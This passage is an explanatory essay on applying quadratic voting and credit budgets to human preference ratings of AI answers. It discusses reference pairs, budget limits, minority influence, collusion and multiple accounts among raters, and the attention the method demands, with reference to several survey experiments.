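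A developer could also put one reference pair in every batch and divide all votes by the number it receives. In the table, the first pair always gets twice as many votes as the second, so the second could serve as the reference. This solves the problem for honest raters but brings back the incentive to exaggerate, because a rater can make all her other preferences look stronger by giving the reference pair very few votes.

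The budget's size also limits the differences raters can record. With 100 credits, quadratic prices and whole votes, a rater can give one pair nine votes and another one vote, but she can't show that a dosage error matters 10,000 times as much as a spelling mistake, which would take 100,000,001 credits. Allowing fractions of a vote would remove this limit in principle, but few raters could say whether a typo deserved 0.01 votes or 0.001.

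### What equal budgets leave out

If one rater's intensities are 8, 4, 4 and 2, and another's are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, both buy 8, 4, 4 and 2 votes. The first rater cares ten times as much about everything in the batch, but her votes don't show it. A patient who depends on a system for medical advice would have no more influence than someone who uses it for amusement.

Supporters can defend equal credits on the same grounds as equal votes, since neither rewards people for claiming to care more.

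Unlike equal votes, credits could also help a minority that keeps losing on the one issue it cares about. Suppose its members care about only one question out of ten, while everyone else cares equally about all ten. With quadratic prices, each minority member can spend all 100 credits on that question and buy 10 votes, while each of the others spends 10 credits on it and buys about 3.2. The minority wins if it makes up more than 24% of the raters, instead of the half it would need with equal votes. With linear prices, it would need only about 9% if the others still spread their credits evenly.

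People with equal credits don't end up with equal numbers of votes. The minority member gets 10 in total, while someone who spreads her credits over ten questions gets about 32. Quadratic pricing stops a small group from dominating one question, but it also gives more total votes to people with broad interests.

### Collusion and extra accounts

Under quadratic prices, each rater's first votes on a pair are the cheapest, so raters can gain by sharing the cost. Suppose two raters have 100 credits each and care about different pairs. Alone, each can buy 10 votes on her own pair. If they agree to spend 50 credits each on both pairs, each rater buys about 7.1 votes per pair, and each pair gets about 14.1 votes in total.

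Raters who disagree can gain from a deal too. In an example from Georgescu and colleagues, five voters cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on the same option, where a negative vote counts against it. The votes total 3 and use 157 credits. If the voters agree to cancel opposing votes, so that only votes of 2 and 1 remain, the total is still 3 but they use only 5 credits. They can spend the other 152 elsewhere.

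Georgescu and colleagues think such deals are mainly a danger in small groups. They cite Weyl's result that a coalition has to be large relative to the electorate to do serious damage, and give the square root of the number of voters as an example. For a million voters this is 1,000 people, who would find it hard to coordinate, but for 100 raters it is only 10. As a defence, they mainly suggest a secret ballot in which nobody can prove how they voted, so people can't check whether their partners kept the deal.

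Someone with several accounts doesn't need partners. Extra accounts would give her more influence under equal voting too, but quadratic prices also let her get more votes from the same number of credits. A hundred credits buy 10 votes on one pair from a single account, but 20 if she splits them equally among four accounts. A developer who hires annotators can check their identities. Open feedback from the public would be much easier to manipulate, although that is where raters are most likely to have a stake.

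### The cost in attention

Dividing a budget among pairs requires more memory than judging each pair separately. The rater has to remember the earlier pairs well enough to decide whether the next one matters more, and she may have to go back and move credits. If the budget covered ten pairs of long answers, she would have to keep twenty texts in mind.

In the US survey experiment, quadratic voting took about as long as the Likert scale with an importance question, not counting a 90-second video that explained the method. About 6% of people in the quadratic voting group dropped out, compared with 1% in the other groups. Cavaillé and colleagues note that Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, found no such difference. *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (2023) reports experiments on how residents vote on a city's budget, in which ballots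 with points were among the slower kinds to fill in.

All these surveys asked about short descriptions of policies or projects, not pairs of long answers. Crowd Dynamics Lab's *Identifying Preferences Is Harder Than You Think* (2025) describes an interface meant to reduce the effort of voting, in which people sort the options into categories before they buy votes. It was tested on 40 participants, who saw either 6 or 24 options, while an annotator may label hundreds of pairs. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), which studies how to align AI systems with many people's preferences, uses pairwise comparisons because asking people for their utilities directly is usually too demanding.

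A developer could start with something closer to storable votes. Raters would make ordinary comparisons and, after every ten pairs, flag the one where getting the better answer mattered most. They wouldn't have to learn any prices, and they would make only one extra choice per ten pairs. The limit would stop them from marking every pair as important, though a flag wouldn't show whether a preference is twice or a hundred times as strong as the others.
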